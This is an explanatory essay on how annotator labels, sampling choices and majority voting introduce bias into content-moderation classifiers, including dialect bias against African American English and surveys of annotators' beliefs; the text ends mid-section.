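# Bias in Labelled Text Data and Ethics by Design in Content Moderation

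## How moderation systems learn from human labels

Content moderation means deciding which posts, comments and messages an online platform will carry, and what to do with the rest. Large platforms receive more text than people could read, so they rely in part on software. A moderation classifier is a model that scores text for violations of a rule, such as a ban on hate speech. Based on the score, the platform may remove the text, show it to fewer people or send it to a human reviewer. Developers train the classifier on examples that people, called annotators, have labelled "abusive" or "not abusive". They usually test it on other examples labelled in the same way.

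Bias in labels is hard to notice because the labels are used for both training and testing. Suppose annotators often mark harmless posts in one dialect as abusive. A classifier trained on their labels will tend to repeat the mistake, and a test set they labelled will count it as correct. Such mistakes may harm the people the rules are meant to protect. *Confronting Abusive Language Online* (Kiritchenko, Nejadgholi and Fraser, 2020) cites reports from Black activists that Facebook deleted posts about their own experiences of racism.

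Ethics by design means addressing ethical requirements from the start of a system's development instead of after its completion. For abuse detection, *Towards Ethics by Design in Online Abusive Content Detection* (Kiritchenko and Nejadgholi, 2020) proposes addressing ethical questions while developers are still defining the task and collecting and labelling the data.

### From a written rule to a removed post

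Building a moderation system begins with defining the violation, and definitions differ. Kiritchenko and colleagues point out that some messages that count as hate speech in one well-known 2016 dataset would not qualify under two other research teams' definitions. The definition also determines whom the system protects. A 2008 European Union law on racism and xenophobia defines punishable hate speech by reference to race, colour, religion, descent and national or ethnic origin. A developer could turn that into two classification tasks, one to decide whether a text targets such a group and one to decide whether it incites violence or hatred. A classifier that performed both tasks perfectly would still miss incitement against gay or disabled people, because the definition does not list them.

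Next, the developers collect posts. Abuse is rare in ordinary traffic, so a random sample would contain very little of it. Researchers instead search for known slurs, words that describe likely targets, or users with a record of abuse. Searching for slurs misses abuse expressed through sarcasm or stereotypes. Searching for likely targets can make identity terms, which are words that name social groups, statistical evidence of abuse. For example, if most of the posts that mention Muslims were collected by searching for anti-Muslim abuse, the classifier may flag harmless sentences that contain the word "Muslim".

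Annotators then need guidelines, the written instructions for choosing a label. Whoever writes them must decide whether annotators should give their own opinion or apply a fixed rule. Bhandari (2023), in *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, argues that neither approach is better in itself and that the choice should suit the dataset's intended use. Bhandari also cites research in which crowd workers, people who take on small paid tasks online, repeated patterns from the instructions' worked examples in their own work. Models trained on the resulting data failed to generalise beyond those patterns.

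Labels also depend on who assigns them. Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, describe an interview study on tweets about gangs. Annotators from the communities being discussed drew on their own experience and labelled the tweets differently from graduate student researchers. General crowdsourcing platforms would have very few such annotators.

The team usually merges the labels for each post into a single gold label, which it treats as correct, and trains the model to predict it. The team also chooses the mix of training examples. According to earlier experiments summarised by Kiritchenko and Nejadgholi, the ratio of offensive to ordinary posts matters more than the size of the dataset. Changing this ratio shifts the balance between false positives (acceptable posts that the system flags) and false negatives (violating posts that it misses).

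A trained classifier gives each post a score, and people set the threshold above which the platform acts. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025), the score is the model's estimate of the probability that a post violates the policy. Developers choose the threshold using a validation set, which consists of labelled posts kept apart for tuning. They choose it to meet a target for precision (the share of flagged posts that violate the policy), recall (the share of violating posts that the system catches), or the penalty assigned to errors.

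Even when a system has a low false positive rate, the share of acceptable posts that it flags, most of the posts it flags can be harmless. Suppose 100 of 10,000 posts are abusive, and the system catches 90 of them but wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It then flags 198 acceptable posts, which is more than two thirds of all the posts it flags. Raising the threshold for flagging would reduce these errors but miss more abuse. If the classifier gives harmless posts in one dialect higher scores on average, using the same threshold for everyone wrongly flags people who write in that dialect more often.

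The harm from an error depends on what the platform does with the flagged post. A reviewer can correct a wrong flag before the post's author notices, which isn't possible when the post is removed automatically. Kiritchenko and colleagues recall that the pandemic pushed platforms towards fully automated moderation in 2020, and that the results were too error-prone. A platform that sends reviewers only posts in some categories or languages therefore protects some users from mistakes better than others.

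Appeals are the last step and can also feed back into the labels. *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, an article from the German technology news site heise, reports that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, trained its moderation models partly on reviewers' past decisions in appeals. Such data includes only contested cases, so users who do not know how to appeal, or who do not try because they expect to lose, contribute no corrections. The quality of the appeal process also matters. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, reports that the only way to appeal a wrongful ban is often more AI, whereas Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says that people make the final decision on disabled accounts.

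### Measuring agreement

Annotators often disagree, especially where moderation is hardest. Two people independently labelled posts from the social network Bluesky for the test set in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026). They disagreed on none of the posts in the "safe" subset, 31 in a random subset, 120 in a subset of posts close to ones that Bluesky had moderated, and 163 in the moderated subset. Most of the disagreements concerned rude, intolerant or threatening content. The annotators resolved 21 of the 314 disagreements through discussion, and a third annotator settled the other 293.

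Raw agreement is a poor guide to the reliability of labels, because two people who rarely use the label "abusive" will agree on most posts by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. For example, two annotators might each call 10 of 100 posts abusive and agree on the labels of 80. If they labelled at random at those rates, both would say "abusive" with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 and both would say "not abusive" with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Chance agreement is therefore 0.82, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about −0.11. The annotators disagreed on 20 posts, so their lists of ten abusive posts had no post in common.

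Agreement between annotators can be low even in published datasets. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) reports a low kappa of 0.27 for GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments labelled for emotion, and a moderate agreement of 0.46 for the hate speech dataset HateXplain. Low agreement may come from vague instructions, careless work, ambiguous posts or a real difference in values, and kappa does not show which. High agreement does not prove that labels are fair either, because annotators with the same blind spot will agree with each other.

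### Gold labels and the majority vote

Teams can merge labels in several ways, and the choice can reverse the result. Suppose ten annotators read a post and three call it toxic. Under a majority vote, the most common method, the gold label is "not toxic". The creators of one dataset surveyed by Kiritchenko and colleagues counted a statement as hateful if at least one annotator did, and a similar rule would label this post toxic. Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit, is trained on the share of annotators who chose a label, so the post would enter its training data with a score of 0.3, as Bhandari explains.

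Voting is appealing because it cancels out random slips. If three annotators read a harmless post and each wrongly flags it with probability p, independently of the others, the majority vote is wrong when at least two of them flag it. Exactly two do so with probability 3p²(1 − p) and all three with probability p³, so the vote is wrong with probability 3p² − 2p³.

| Chance that one annotator wrongly flags the post | Chance that a vote of three does |
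|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.028 |
| 0.30 | 0.216 |
| 0.60 | 0.648 |

Now suppose that annotators wrongly flag harmless posts at a rate of 0.10 for one group of users and 0.30 for another. Voting lowers the error rate for both groups, but the second group's rate goes from three times the first's with a single annotator to 7.7 times in the gold labels. When annotators misjudge a kind of post more often than not, as in the last row, voting raises the error rate.

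Measured in percentage points, the gap between the groups in this example narrows slightly, from 20 to 18.8. When the rates are closer to one half, the gap widens. Rates of 0.40 and 0.50, for instance, become 0.352 and 0.500, so a gap of 10 points grows to almost 15. *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues, 2026) studies the difference between groups in the share of items that receive a positive label, such as "toxic", and proves an upper limit on that difference after a majority vote. When annotators all lean the same way, the limit rises roughly with the square root of their number, so the paper calls majority voting in small crowds a "bias accumulator".

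The gap may not reach this upper limit, but their simulations support the same conclusion. With mostly competent annotators, voting amplified the gap when there were fewer than 15 annotators, and the gap approached that of the true labels as the number of annotators grew. Moderation datasets tend to have few annotators per post. The Gab Hate Corpus, which contains 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, has an average of 3.13, according to Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues.

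The formula for three annotators also assumes that they err independently, which is false if they share a prejudice or are all unfamiliar with a dialect. In the extreme case, all three misread the same posts, so voting leaves the second group's error rate at 0.30 while the first group's still falls to 0.028, a ratio of nearly 11. Adding more annotators of the same kind would not lower the second group's rate.

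Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues describe another defect of deciding labels by a vote on each post. One annotator's labels tend to be consistent with each other because they express one set of values. After a vote, two sentences containing the same phrase can receive opposite gold labels just because different people read them. The model then has to learn from an inconsistency that no individual annotator introduced. Releasing disaggregated labels, which record each annotator's choices separately, at least lets later researchers see how the inconsistency arose.

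### Four meanings of "bias"

Researchers use the word "bias" for at least four different things. Suppose a forum wants to detect abuse of gay people, and some posts contain the word "queer", which some people use as an insult and others use to describe themselves. If the developers collect their examples from hostile threads, nearly every use of the word in the data will be an insult, which is sampling bias. If annotators who know the friendly use label posts containing the word differently from annotators who do not, that systematic difference is annotator bias. The finished classifier might wrongly flag 15% of harmless posts by gay users and 5% of harmless posts by everyone else, which is bias in the sense of unequal error rates. Finally, the forum might ban the word regardless of who uses it. A classifier that removed a gay user's description of herself would then be applying the rule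 correctly, so the bias would be in the rule.

People disagree over which of these is a fault. A skewed sample is often deliberate, because a classifier would learn very little from a dataset with hardly any abuse in it. People usually object when the skew ties abuse to a particular group or dialect.

Researchers disagree about how to treat differences between annotators. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviews 346 papers on data annotation and concludes that "ground truth" is the product of choices about whom to recruit, how to frame the task and how to merge the answers. It argues that disagreement carries information about how different people experience a text, and that methods that treat it as noise mistake legitimate differences in perspective for error. This position is often called perspectivism. It conflicts with the practical needs of a platform that has promised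 all its users the same rule. For moderation systems, Bhandari recommends precise instructions and reference examples to minimise the influence of annotators' own opinions. This works well enough for a ban on publishing home addresses, but less well for a ban on "demeaning" language, because the rule leaves the judgement to the reader and somebody must still decide whose reading counts.

Dainow and Brey (2021) state that fairness does not require identical outcomes but does rule out discrimination by characteristics such as race, gender or religion. They wrote this in *Ethics By Design and Ethics of Use Approaches for Artificial Intelligence*, a guidance document requested by the European Commission. A gap in removals between groups is therefore weak evidence of unfairness on its own. As Singer and colleagues show, an annotator who treats identical items identically can still flag one group's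 items more often if the two groups' items differ. A gap in false positive rates is a more direct sign of unfair treatment, but calculating it requires knowing which posts were harmless, and researchers normally go back to the gold labels for that.

Kiritchenko and colleagues describe a conflict between freedom of speech and respect for equality and dignity. They argue that the two also depend on each other, since threats and insults can drive members of minorities out of a conversation. Better labels cannot settle which speech a platform's rules should allow.

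### Language models still need labels

Many platforms now use large language models for some of this work, or are preparing to. A platform can give one of these general-purpose text models its written policy and a post and ask for a verdict, a method known as policy prompting. *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, describes Meta and other technology companies as actively moving in this direction. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that AI of some kind was doing half of Meta's content review by June 2026.

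With such a model, a developer may need far fewer labelled examples for training. But people still write the rule, and they still need labelled posts to check whether the model applies it correctly. Before deployment, Meta compares its models' decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, in effect treating the reviewers' judgements as the gold labels. This comparison will not reveal a blind spot that the reviewers share.

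Some newer systems also use human labels while they run. In *Case as Judge* (2026), the software decides on a new post by looking up similar past cases that human moderators have labelled, and each case that is similar enough counts as a vote. When the policy changes, moderators search for the affected cases and relabel them. They revise and review the labels in a starting batch of cases until annotators agree on more than 95% of the batch, and only then accept it.

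## Analyses of existing datasets

Researchers reuse published datasets for years, so a flaw in one can spread to many classifiers. They can look for such flaws by counting how often particular words, authors and dialects occur with each label, without recruiting annotators.

### How collectors find abuse

Finding abuse by random sampling takes a great deal of labelling. In *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) drew 240,000 tweets at random from one day in September 2022 and had three people label each one. On average, 0.7% were hateful. That is about 1,700 tweets, or more than 400 individual judgements for each hateful tweet found. The 20,000 tweets from Kenya included 31 hateful ones.

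Most dataset creators have deliberately searched for abusive posts. *Detection of Abusive Language* (Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer, 2019) examined six frequently cited datasets and found that none was a purely random sample. The creators of three started with random posts, then added others that were likely to be abusive, such as posts by users whom moderators had blocked for personal attacks. The creators of the other three largely determined the topics, for example by choosing particular search terms or Facebook pages.

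In *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017) searched Twitter for terms from HateBase, an online lexicon of words that internet users had identified as hate speech, and collected the timelines of the 33,458 users they found. From these they drew about 25,000 tweets that contained a term from the lexicon. At least three crowd workers sorted each tweet into "hate speech", "offensive language" or "neither". By majority vote, only 5% were hate speech, while 76% were offensive and about 17% were neither.

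The list also brought in harmless tweets through terms such as "charlie" and "bird". Some other terms are common in African American English (AAE), and people used them on Twitter far more often than the rest of the list. As a result, the corpus over-represents AAE, as Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) later pointed out in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*.

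### Skewed topics and authors

Collecting tweets by topic can lead a classifier to treat the topic's ordinary vocabulary as a sign of abuse. Waseem and Hovy's 2016 dataset of racist and sexist tweets, which Wiegand and colleagues call the most frequently used in the field, came from a search for 17 terms. Many of the sexist tweets were about women as football commentators, so "commentator", "football" and "announcer" were among the ten words most strongly associated with abuse. Wiegand and colleagues trained a classifier on the dataset and tested it on 500 random tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70% of them, although the researchers judged that at most 5% were abusive.

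Authorship was just as skewed. Two accounts had written more than 70% of the sexist tweets, and one account had written 99% of the racist ones. A classifier can do well on such data by learning to recognise three people's writing habits.

The usual test does not reveal this, because its tweets come from the same collection as the training tweets. Wiegand and colleagues instead tested each classifier on the other datasets and measured F1, a score out of 100 that combines precision and recall. The classifier trained on Waseem and Hovy's tweets scored 80.5 on its own dataset but between 53.0 and 61.7 on the other five.

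Moving between websites could explain some of that drop, but another comparison suggests it is not the main reason. In 2018, Founta and colleagues published a dataset of about 100,000 tweets, most of them close to a random sample. A classifier trained on Wikipedia comments scored 85.8 on these tweets, nearly as high as the 87.3 of a classifier trained on the tweets themselves. The classifier trained on Waseem and Hovy's data scored only 60.9, even though both datasets came from Twitter. Sampling is the likelier cause, but the comparison does not isolate its effect, because Waseem and Hovy labelled only racism and sexism, whereas Founta and colleagues had a general category for abuse.

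### Dialect and the label "offensive"

The best-known analysis of this kind, *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019), examines dialect in the Davidson corpus, which the paper describes as seeded with 1,000 HateBase terms, and in the Founta corpus. It estimates each tweet's dialect with a language model that Blodgett and colleagues built in 2016 from geolocated tweets and US census data. The model learned which words were typical of areas with different racial and ethnic populations, and it gives the probability that a tweet is in AAE or in "white-aligned" English.

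Sap and colleagues then correlated the AAE probability with each label. A correlation of 1 means a perfect linear relationship, and 0 means none. In the Davidson corpus, the correlation was 0.42 for "offensive", −0.41 for "neither" and −0.06 for "hate speech". In the Founta corpus, it was about 0.35 for "abusive" and 0.14 for "hateful".

Next, they trained a classifier on each corpus and looked at its mistakes on held-out tweets. Each row below gives the false positive rate for a label, which is the share of tweets the classifier gave that label among those that annotators had labelled differently.

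| Training corpus | Label wrongly assigned | AAE tweets | White-aligned tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Davidson | Hate speech | 0.8% | 3.8% |
| Davidson | Neither | 1.1% | 7.9% |
| Founta | Abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Founta | Hateful | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| Founta | None | 4.2% | 30.5% |

The classifiers were also more likely to miss abusive, hateful or spam tweets in white-aligned English than in AAE. The one trained on Founta's data failed to flag 30.5% of the white-aligned tweets that annotators had given one of these labels, compared with 4.2% of such tweets in AAE.

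The 46.3% figure covers only AAE tweets whose gold label was not "offensive", and a few of those were hate speech, so not all were harmless. The classifier also labelled 94.3% of all AAE tweets correctly, which is consistent with the 46.3% only if at most about one AAE tweet in eight had a label other than "offensive". A classifier trained on such data therefore has very few examples of acceptable AAE to learn from.

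Sap and colleagues also ran the classifiers on 5.4 million tweets by 4,132 people who had stated their race in a survey. The classifier trained on the Davidson corpus gave tweets by African American authors an average 20.0% probability of being offensive, compared with 13.5% for tweets by white authors. With the Founta corpus, the averages for "abusive" were 10.8% and 7.4%. These gaps are smaller than those between dialects, but measuring them did not require guessing anything about the authors from their words.

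Davidson and colleagues separately audited five Twitter datasets in the same year, including the 2017 corpus. They trained a simple word-based classifier on each dataset and applied it to tweets by users who wrote mostly in AAE ("black-aligned" tweets) or mostly in white-aligned English. In nine of eleven comparisons, black-aligned tweets received the negative label significantly more often. The classifier trained on the 2017 corpus labelled 17.3% of black-aligned tweets as offensive and 4.9% as hate speech, compared with 6.5% and 1.9% of white-aligned tweets.

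The hate speech result seems to contradict the slightly negative correlation in Sap and colleagues' analysis, possibly because every tweet in the 2017 corpus contains a HateBase term, while most ordinary tweets do not. One such term, the n-word spelled with a final "a", appeared in 2.25% of black-aligned tweets and 0.15% of white-aligned ones. When Davidson and colleagues compared only tweets containing this word, the gap for hate speech reversed, to 57.8% for black-aligned tweets and 64.5% for white-aligned ones. The gap for "offensive" narrowed but remained, at 41.8% and 34.7% respectively.

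The frequency of particular words explains some of the difference in how often classifiers label black-aligned and white-aligned tweets as hate speech, but probably not all of it. Among tweets containing "bitch", the classifier trained on the Founta corpus labelled black-aligned tweets as hate speech 2.7 times as often as white-aligned ones, a wider gap than in ordinary tweets. *Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling* (Davidson and Bhattacharya, 2020) later found that certain topics in the corpus were both disproportionately associated with African American English and disproportionately labelled abusive.

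### Separating sampling from judgement

It is tempting to conclude that annotators misread AAE. They may well have done so, but these analyses cannot establish it.

One difficulty is the measure of dialect, which both teams took from Blodgett and colleagues. It infers dialect from a tweet's words, so a single word can raise both the tweet's AAE score and its chance of a negative label such as "offensive". The measure is also a rough guide to race. Among the survey participants, its correlation with being African American was only 0.21.

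Sap and colleagues also assumed that the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in another. They acknowledged this in a footnote and said testing it would require a deep understanding of each community's norms. Davidson and colleagues expected white-aligned tweets to contain more racist abuse, since African Americans are often its targets. However, they had no reliable labels for the tweets they compared, so they could not rule out that real differences in the rate of abuse had produced some of their results.

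Even with a perfect measure of dialect, the correlation between AAE and "offensive" labels could come entirely from sampling. Suppose a search by word list returns 1,000 AAE tweets, 900 of them with a swear word, and 1,000 white-aligned tweets, 500 with a swear word and 500 with harmless terms like "bird". Annotators then label only the tweets with a swear word "offensive". The correlation would be 0.44, slightly higher than in the Davidson corpus, although the annotators had treated both dialects identically. To isolate the annotators' judgement, a researcher has to keep the tweets the same and change what annotators know about them, as Sap and colleagues did in a small labelling experiment.

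A defender of the labels could also reply that some rules prohibit profanity. If a children's forum banned all swearing, an annotator who enforced that ban on AAE tweets would be labelling them correctly. This is a fair reply to the correlations, but it is less convincing for the false positives, because the annotators had not labelled those tweets offensive. It also depends on the label matching a rule. Davidson and colleagues gave the crowd workers in 2017 a definition of hate speech, but "offensive" did not mean a breach of any particular platform's policy. A platform that removed posts because of that label would be enforcing the crowd workers' taste.

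Researchers disagree about how to label the n-word. Some have counted the form ending in "a" as hateful. The 2017 team let crowd workers decide, and many chose "offensive". Waseem and others objected that the word should never count as offensive, because it is common among AAE speakers. Davidson and colleagues agreed in 2019 that platforms should not penalise African Americans for using it, but asked what should happen when a white user directs it at a Black user. A label attached to the text alone cannot distinguish the two cases.

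The findings of 2017 to 2019 concern small classifiers that predate today's large language models, but some of the data is still in circulation. Waseem and Hovy's dataset and the Davidson corpus both appear in *The unappreciated role of intent in algorithmic moderation of abusive content* (Wang, Koneru and colleagues, 2025), a review of training data for abuse detection. Tonneau and colleagues adopted a similar three-way division into hateful, offensive and neutral for *HateDay*. Other collections are in active use. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) reported agreement figures for HateXplain and GoEmotions, and *"You" Is Not Toxic* (October 2026) used a language model to relabel every comment in Civil Comments, a collection of comments on articles.

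### Definitions, disputed labels and missing context

Many datasets can't be combined to cancel out their individual flaws because their definitions are incompatible, according to research cited by Bhandari. The prompt in *"You" Is Not Toxic* defines a toxic comment partly by its effect, as one likely to make the reader leave the discussion. *HateDay* defines hate by its target and includes political groups, so "Greens are vermin" counts as hateful. Political hate made up as much as 66% of the hate in its German sample, and none of it would count under the list of protected groups in the 2008 European Union law.

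Researchers also dispute individual labels within a single dataset. Van Aken, Risch and colleagues (2018), in *Challenges for Toxic Comment Classification*, analysed the errors of a group of classifiers and listed inconsistent labels among the open problems. *Cross-Domain Toxic Spans Detection* (2023) tested systems that mark which words in a post are toxic, and found the original label doubtful in 40.9% of the errors sampled from HateXplain and in 23.5% of those from another dataset. The systems' errors are likely to include the hardest posts, so the share of doubtful labels in the full datasets could be much lower. Deciding that a label is doubtful is also a judgement, although some labels are plainly wrong. In the Davidson corpus, for example, crowd workers labelled as hate speech a tweet that asked why nobody was boycotting the "racist" team name "Redskins".

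Raw agreement is misleading for rare labels in that corpus too. The crowdsourcing company reported 92% agreement overall. By majority vote, 5% of tweets were labelled hate speech, but the workers were unanimous about that label for only 1.3% of tweets. At least one worker therefore disagreed with roughly three quarters of the gold labels for hate speech.

Some of this disagreement may come from how little context annotators see. Platform rules often depend on the author's intention. Instagram, for example, may allow a user to share hate speech to challenge it if the user makes this intention clear. Of the 42 dataset papers that Wang and colleagues reviewed, 20 mentioned intent in the annotation instructions or definitions, 15 gave annotators some context, such as the surrounding conversation, and 14 asked them to identify the target. Only three did all of these. Crowd workers labelling the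 Davidson corpus were told to consider the context in which words appeared, but they saw only the tweet itself.

The review relied on the papers' own descriptions, and some annotators may have received fuller instructions than these. Wang and colleagues warn that adding context raises privacy concerns, tires annotators and can lower agreement, because people interpret the same background differently. They also accept that moderators could judge posts by observable harm instead of intention. That approach would better suit a dataset of isolated posts, but a classifier trained on such a dataset would still be a poor match for a policy that makes exceptions for quotation or protest.

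### Languages and countries

*From Languages to Geographies* (Tonneau, Liu et al., 2024) surveyed 75 hate speech datasets in eight languages and found that the English share fell from 100% in 2016 to 39% in 2023. Arabic had the second most datasets, with 12.

Counting languages hides differences between countries that share one. Where they could, the researchers inferred the locations of the tweets' writers, but they could locate only 8% of the posts in the English datasets, so the results are rough. Most of these writers were from the United States or the United Kingdom, while India, Nigeria and Pakistan were under-represented relative to their numbers of English speakers. A classifier trained on such data may remove harmless Pakistani posts if it has learned only the British use of "Paki", which is a racial slur in Britain but a neutral abbreviation in Pakistan.

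Annotators may also come from a different place than the texts they label. About 48% of the workers who labelled the English tweets in Founta's dataset were in Venezuela, and Davidson and colleagues note that the dataset's creators did not consider whether this affected the results. Other English datasets may have the same problem undetected, since Tonneau and colleagues found none that reported the origin of both its texts and its annotators. About two thirds of the Spanish and Arabic datasets reported both, and the origins at least partly matched.

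In *HateDay*, Tonneau and colleagues tested publicly available classifiers and two small language models, using average precision, which summarises precision across all levels of recall. Scores averaged 40% on existing academic datasets but 9.4% on random tweets. Part of this drop reflects how rare hate is in a random sample, but a platform would face the same low precision. The best systems averaged 23.1% for the five European languages and 9.3% for Arabic, Indonesian and Turkish.

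Collecting more data of the same kind may not help much. Across the twelve languages and countries in *HateDay*, performance did not correlate significantly with the number of labelled examples. It correlated strongly (0.76) with how closely the targets in existing datasets matched the targets of hate in the random tweets. For two thirds of the languages and countries, for example, political hate was much more common on Twitter than in the datasets. Twelve data points are too few to be conclusive, and some of the samples contained very little hate, but the pattern fits Wiegand and colleagues' warning about topics.

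### Sampling without a word list

Rahman, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2021), in *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, used pooling, a method from search engine research, as an alternative to choosing tweets at random or with a list of slurs. They started with a large random collection of tweets and trained five types of classifier on each of five older datasets. They kept every tweet that at least one of the resulting 25 classifiers scored above a threshold, then drew tweets at random from this pool for people to label. Lowering the threshold makes the selection more like a random sample, but annotators then find less hate for the same effort.

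About 14% of the labelled tweets were hateful, a much higher share than in a random sample. The method also found hate that a word list would have missed. For every 100 hateful tweets that contained a known hate word, 14.6 did not, compared with 10.4 in the Founta corpus and none in datasets collected only by keyword. Classifiers perform worst on these tweets. The best of three models had an F1 of 47.8 on hateful tweets with a known hate word and 26.7 on those without, although the test set had only 15 without.

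Pooling depends on older datasets, so Rahman and colleagues also tried active learning, which can start from a handful of examples. They trained a model on five hateful and five harmless tweets, took the tweet it scored as most likely to be hateful, added the human label for that tweet and retrained the model. By repeating this step, they found about 80% of the hateful tweets after half the labelling. This was a simulation on tweets that pooling had already selected and people had labelled, so it does not show how well the method would find hateful tweets across Twitter as a whole.

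Neither technique makes the labels more reliable. The annotators' kappa was only 0.16, even though the task broke the decision into smaller questions. Pooling can also carry over the skew of the older data. Five of the 25 classifiers were trained on the Davidson corpus, and they may have selected many harmless tweets in AAE. If annotators recognised those tweets as harmless, the new dataset would gain the examples of acceptable AAE that the Davidson corpus lacked. Otherwise, it would repeat that corpus's skew.

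## Surveys of annotators: background, belief and disagreement

Annotators' backgrounds and beliefs may affect whether they recognise harmless AAE, or any other speech that outsiders tend to misread. Researchers study this by asking a varied group of people to label posts and then answer questions about themselves. These surveys can show that some kinds of annotator give higher ratings than others, but they show why less reliably, because researchers cannot randomly assign people a race or a political outlook.

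### Beliefs and toxicity ratings

In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 people in the United States to rate how offensive and how racist the same 15 posts were. They chose five anti-Black posts, five in AAE and five containing swear words, with no post in more than one category. After rating the posts, participants filled in questionnaires on seven attitudes. To measure racist beliefs, for example, the researchers asked whether minorities were demanding too much.

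The table shows how some of these attitudes correlated with annotators' average ratings. A dash means the correlation was not statistically significant, and the 0.08 narrowly missed significance.

| Annotator's attitude | Anti-Black posts, rated as racist | AAE posts, rated as racist | Vulgar posts, rated as offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.57 | 0.09 | – |
| Support for free offensive speech | −0.47 | – | – |
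| Conservatism | −0.44 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| Traditionalism | −0.24 | – | 0.25 |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | 0.53 | – | – |

Annotators with more racist beliefs saw much less racism in the anti-Black posts. They also found these posts less offensive (−0.51), as did supporters of free offensive speech (−0.39) and conservatives (−0.37).

The correlation with racist beliefs is partly circular. One of the anti-Black posts played down anti-Black racism, and the questionnaire asked whether discrimination was still a problem. People who agree with a post are unlikely to call it racist. The correlation still matters in practice to a moderation team, which could unknowingly hire annotators who share the opinions its rules prohibit.

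None of the attitudes correlated significantly with how offensive annotators found the AAE posts. Black and white annotators also did not differ significantly in their offensiveness ratings of these posts, although Sap and colleagues had expected white annotators to rate them as more toxic. The difference was 0.14 standard deviations, compared with 0.30 for the anti-Black posts, which Black annotators found more offensive. However, only about 83 of the 641 participants were Black, so the margin of error is roughly 0.23 standard deviations in either direction, and the survey could have missed a modest difference. The AAE posts were also easy cases, free of swearing and chosen because three trained research assistants had agreed about them.

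A second study, closer to how teams usually label datasets, had 173 people rate 571 posts. Each post received six ratings, two each from white conservatives, white liberals and Black annotators. Annotators with more racist beliefs again rated anti-Black posts as less offensive (regression coefficient −0.13) and less racist (−0.19). Conservatives rated AAE posts as more offensive (0.14) and more racist (0.21). Supporters of free offensive speech also rated AAE posts as more racist (0.22), although they tended to see less racism in anti-Black posts. A general tolerance of offensive speech would have lowered their racism ratings for both kinds of post.

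The AAE posts in the second study, unlike those in the first, could contain swear words and slurs. Conservatives in the first study had objected to swearing but had not found clean AAE posts more offensive than other annotators did. Conservatives in the second study may therefore have been reacting more to particular words than to the dialect. When Sap and colleagues looked only at AAE posts containing the n-word with a final "a", the coefficient for conservatism and racism ratings rose to 0.47, more than twice its value for AAE posts in general.

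They also compared the annotators' ratings with toxicity scores from Perspective API. On anti-Black posts, the scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of annotators who were above average in racist beliefs, and at 0.17 with those of the others. On AAE posts, the scores matched women's racism ratings more closely than men's (a difference of 0.22) and white annotators' slightly more closely than Black annotators' (0.08).

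Sap and colleagues called this comparison a pilot study, and the evidence on any one group is weak. Of their 80 comparisons, 20 passed a lenient significance test (p < 0.1), while chance alone would produce about eight. The result for racist beliefs had a p-value of 0.056 and may also have a statistical explanation. If annotators who rejected racist beliefs gave nearly all the anti-Black posts high ratings, their ratings would vary little, and no classifier's scores could correlate strongly with them.

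Other research suggests that classifiers pick up annotators' attitudes. Mostafazadeh Davani, Atari and colleagues, in a study cited by Sap and colleagues, concluded that hate speech classifiers learn social stereotypes similar to those people hold.

### Expertise and shared identity

Annotators' experience with the subject can matter as well as their beliefs. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) report in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* that amateurs in a 2016 study by Waseem labelled more text as hate speech than experts did, even though both groups had received training. A team that replaces experts with crowd workers may therefore get a stricter classifier without changing its labelling rule.

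Sap and colleagues point out that some dataset creators have deliberately chosen crowd workers with liberal views. Such workers may agree more often simply because they share blind spots.

How annotators judge a post seems to depend more on whether they share the identity it attacks than on their background in general. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites as an example a 2022 study by Goyal and colleagues, in which whether annotators were LGBTQ mattered most when they were judging homophobic content.

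Much larger surveys allow comparisons between more groups. In one that Kumar and colleagues published in 2021, 17,280 people rated more than 100,000 comments from Reddit, Twitter and the message board 4chan on a five-point scale. Most comments received only five ratings, which is enough to compare large groups across thousands of comments but shows very little about how any group sees a particular comment.

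### How much background explains

Knowing an annotator's background doesn't help much in predicting that person's labels. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, treat each label as the sum of three parts:

judgement = item baseline + demographic shift + individual residual

A judgement is 1 if the annotator calls the post offensive and 0 otherwise. The baseline is the share of a broad pool of annotators who would call it offensive. The demographic shift is the average difference from that baseline among people with the annotator's background. The residual covers everything else, such as personal taste or a careless click.

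Suppose 60% of women and 40% of men find a post offensive, and half the annotators are women. The baseline is 0.5 and the shift for women is +0.1. The residual is 0.4 for a woman who finds the post offensive, because 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.4 = 1, and −0.6 for a woman who does not.

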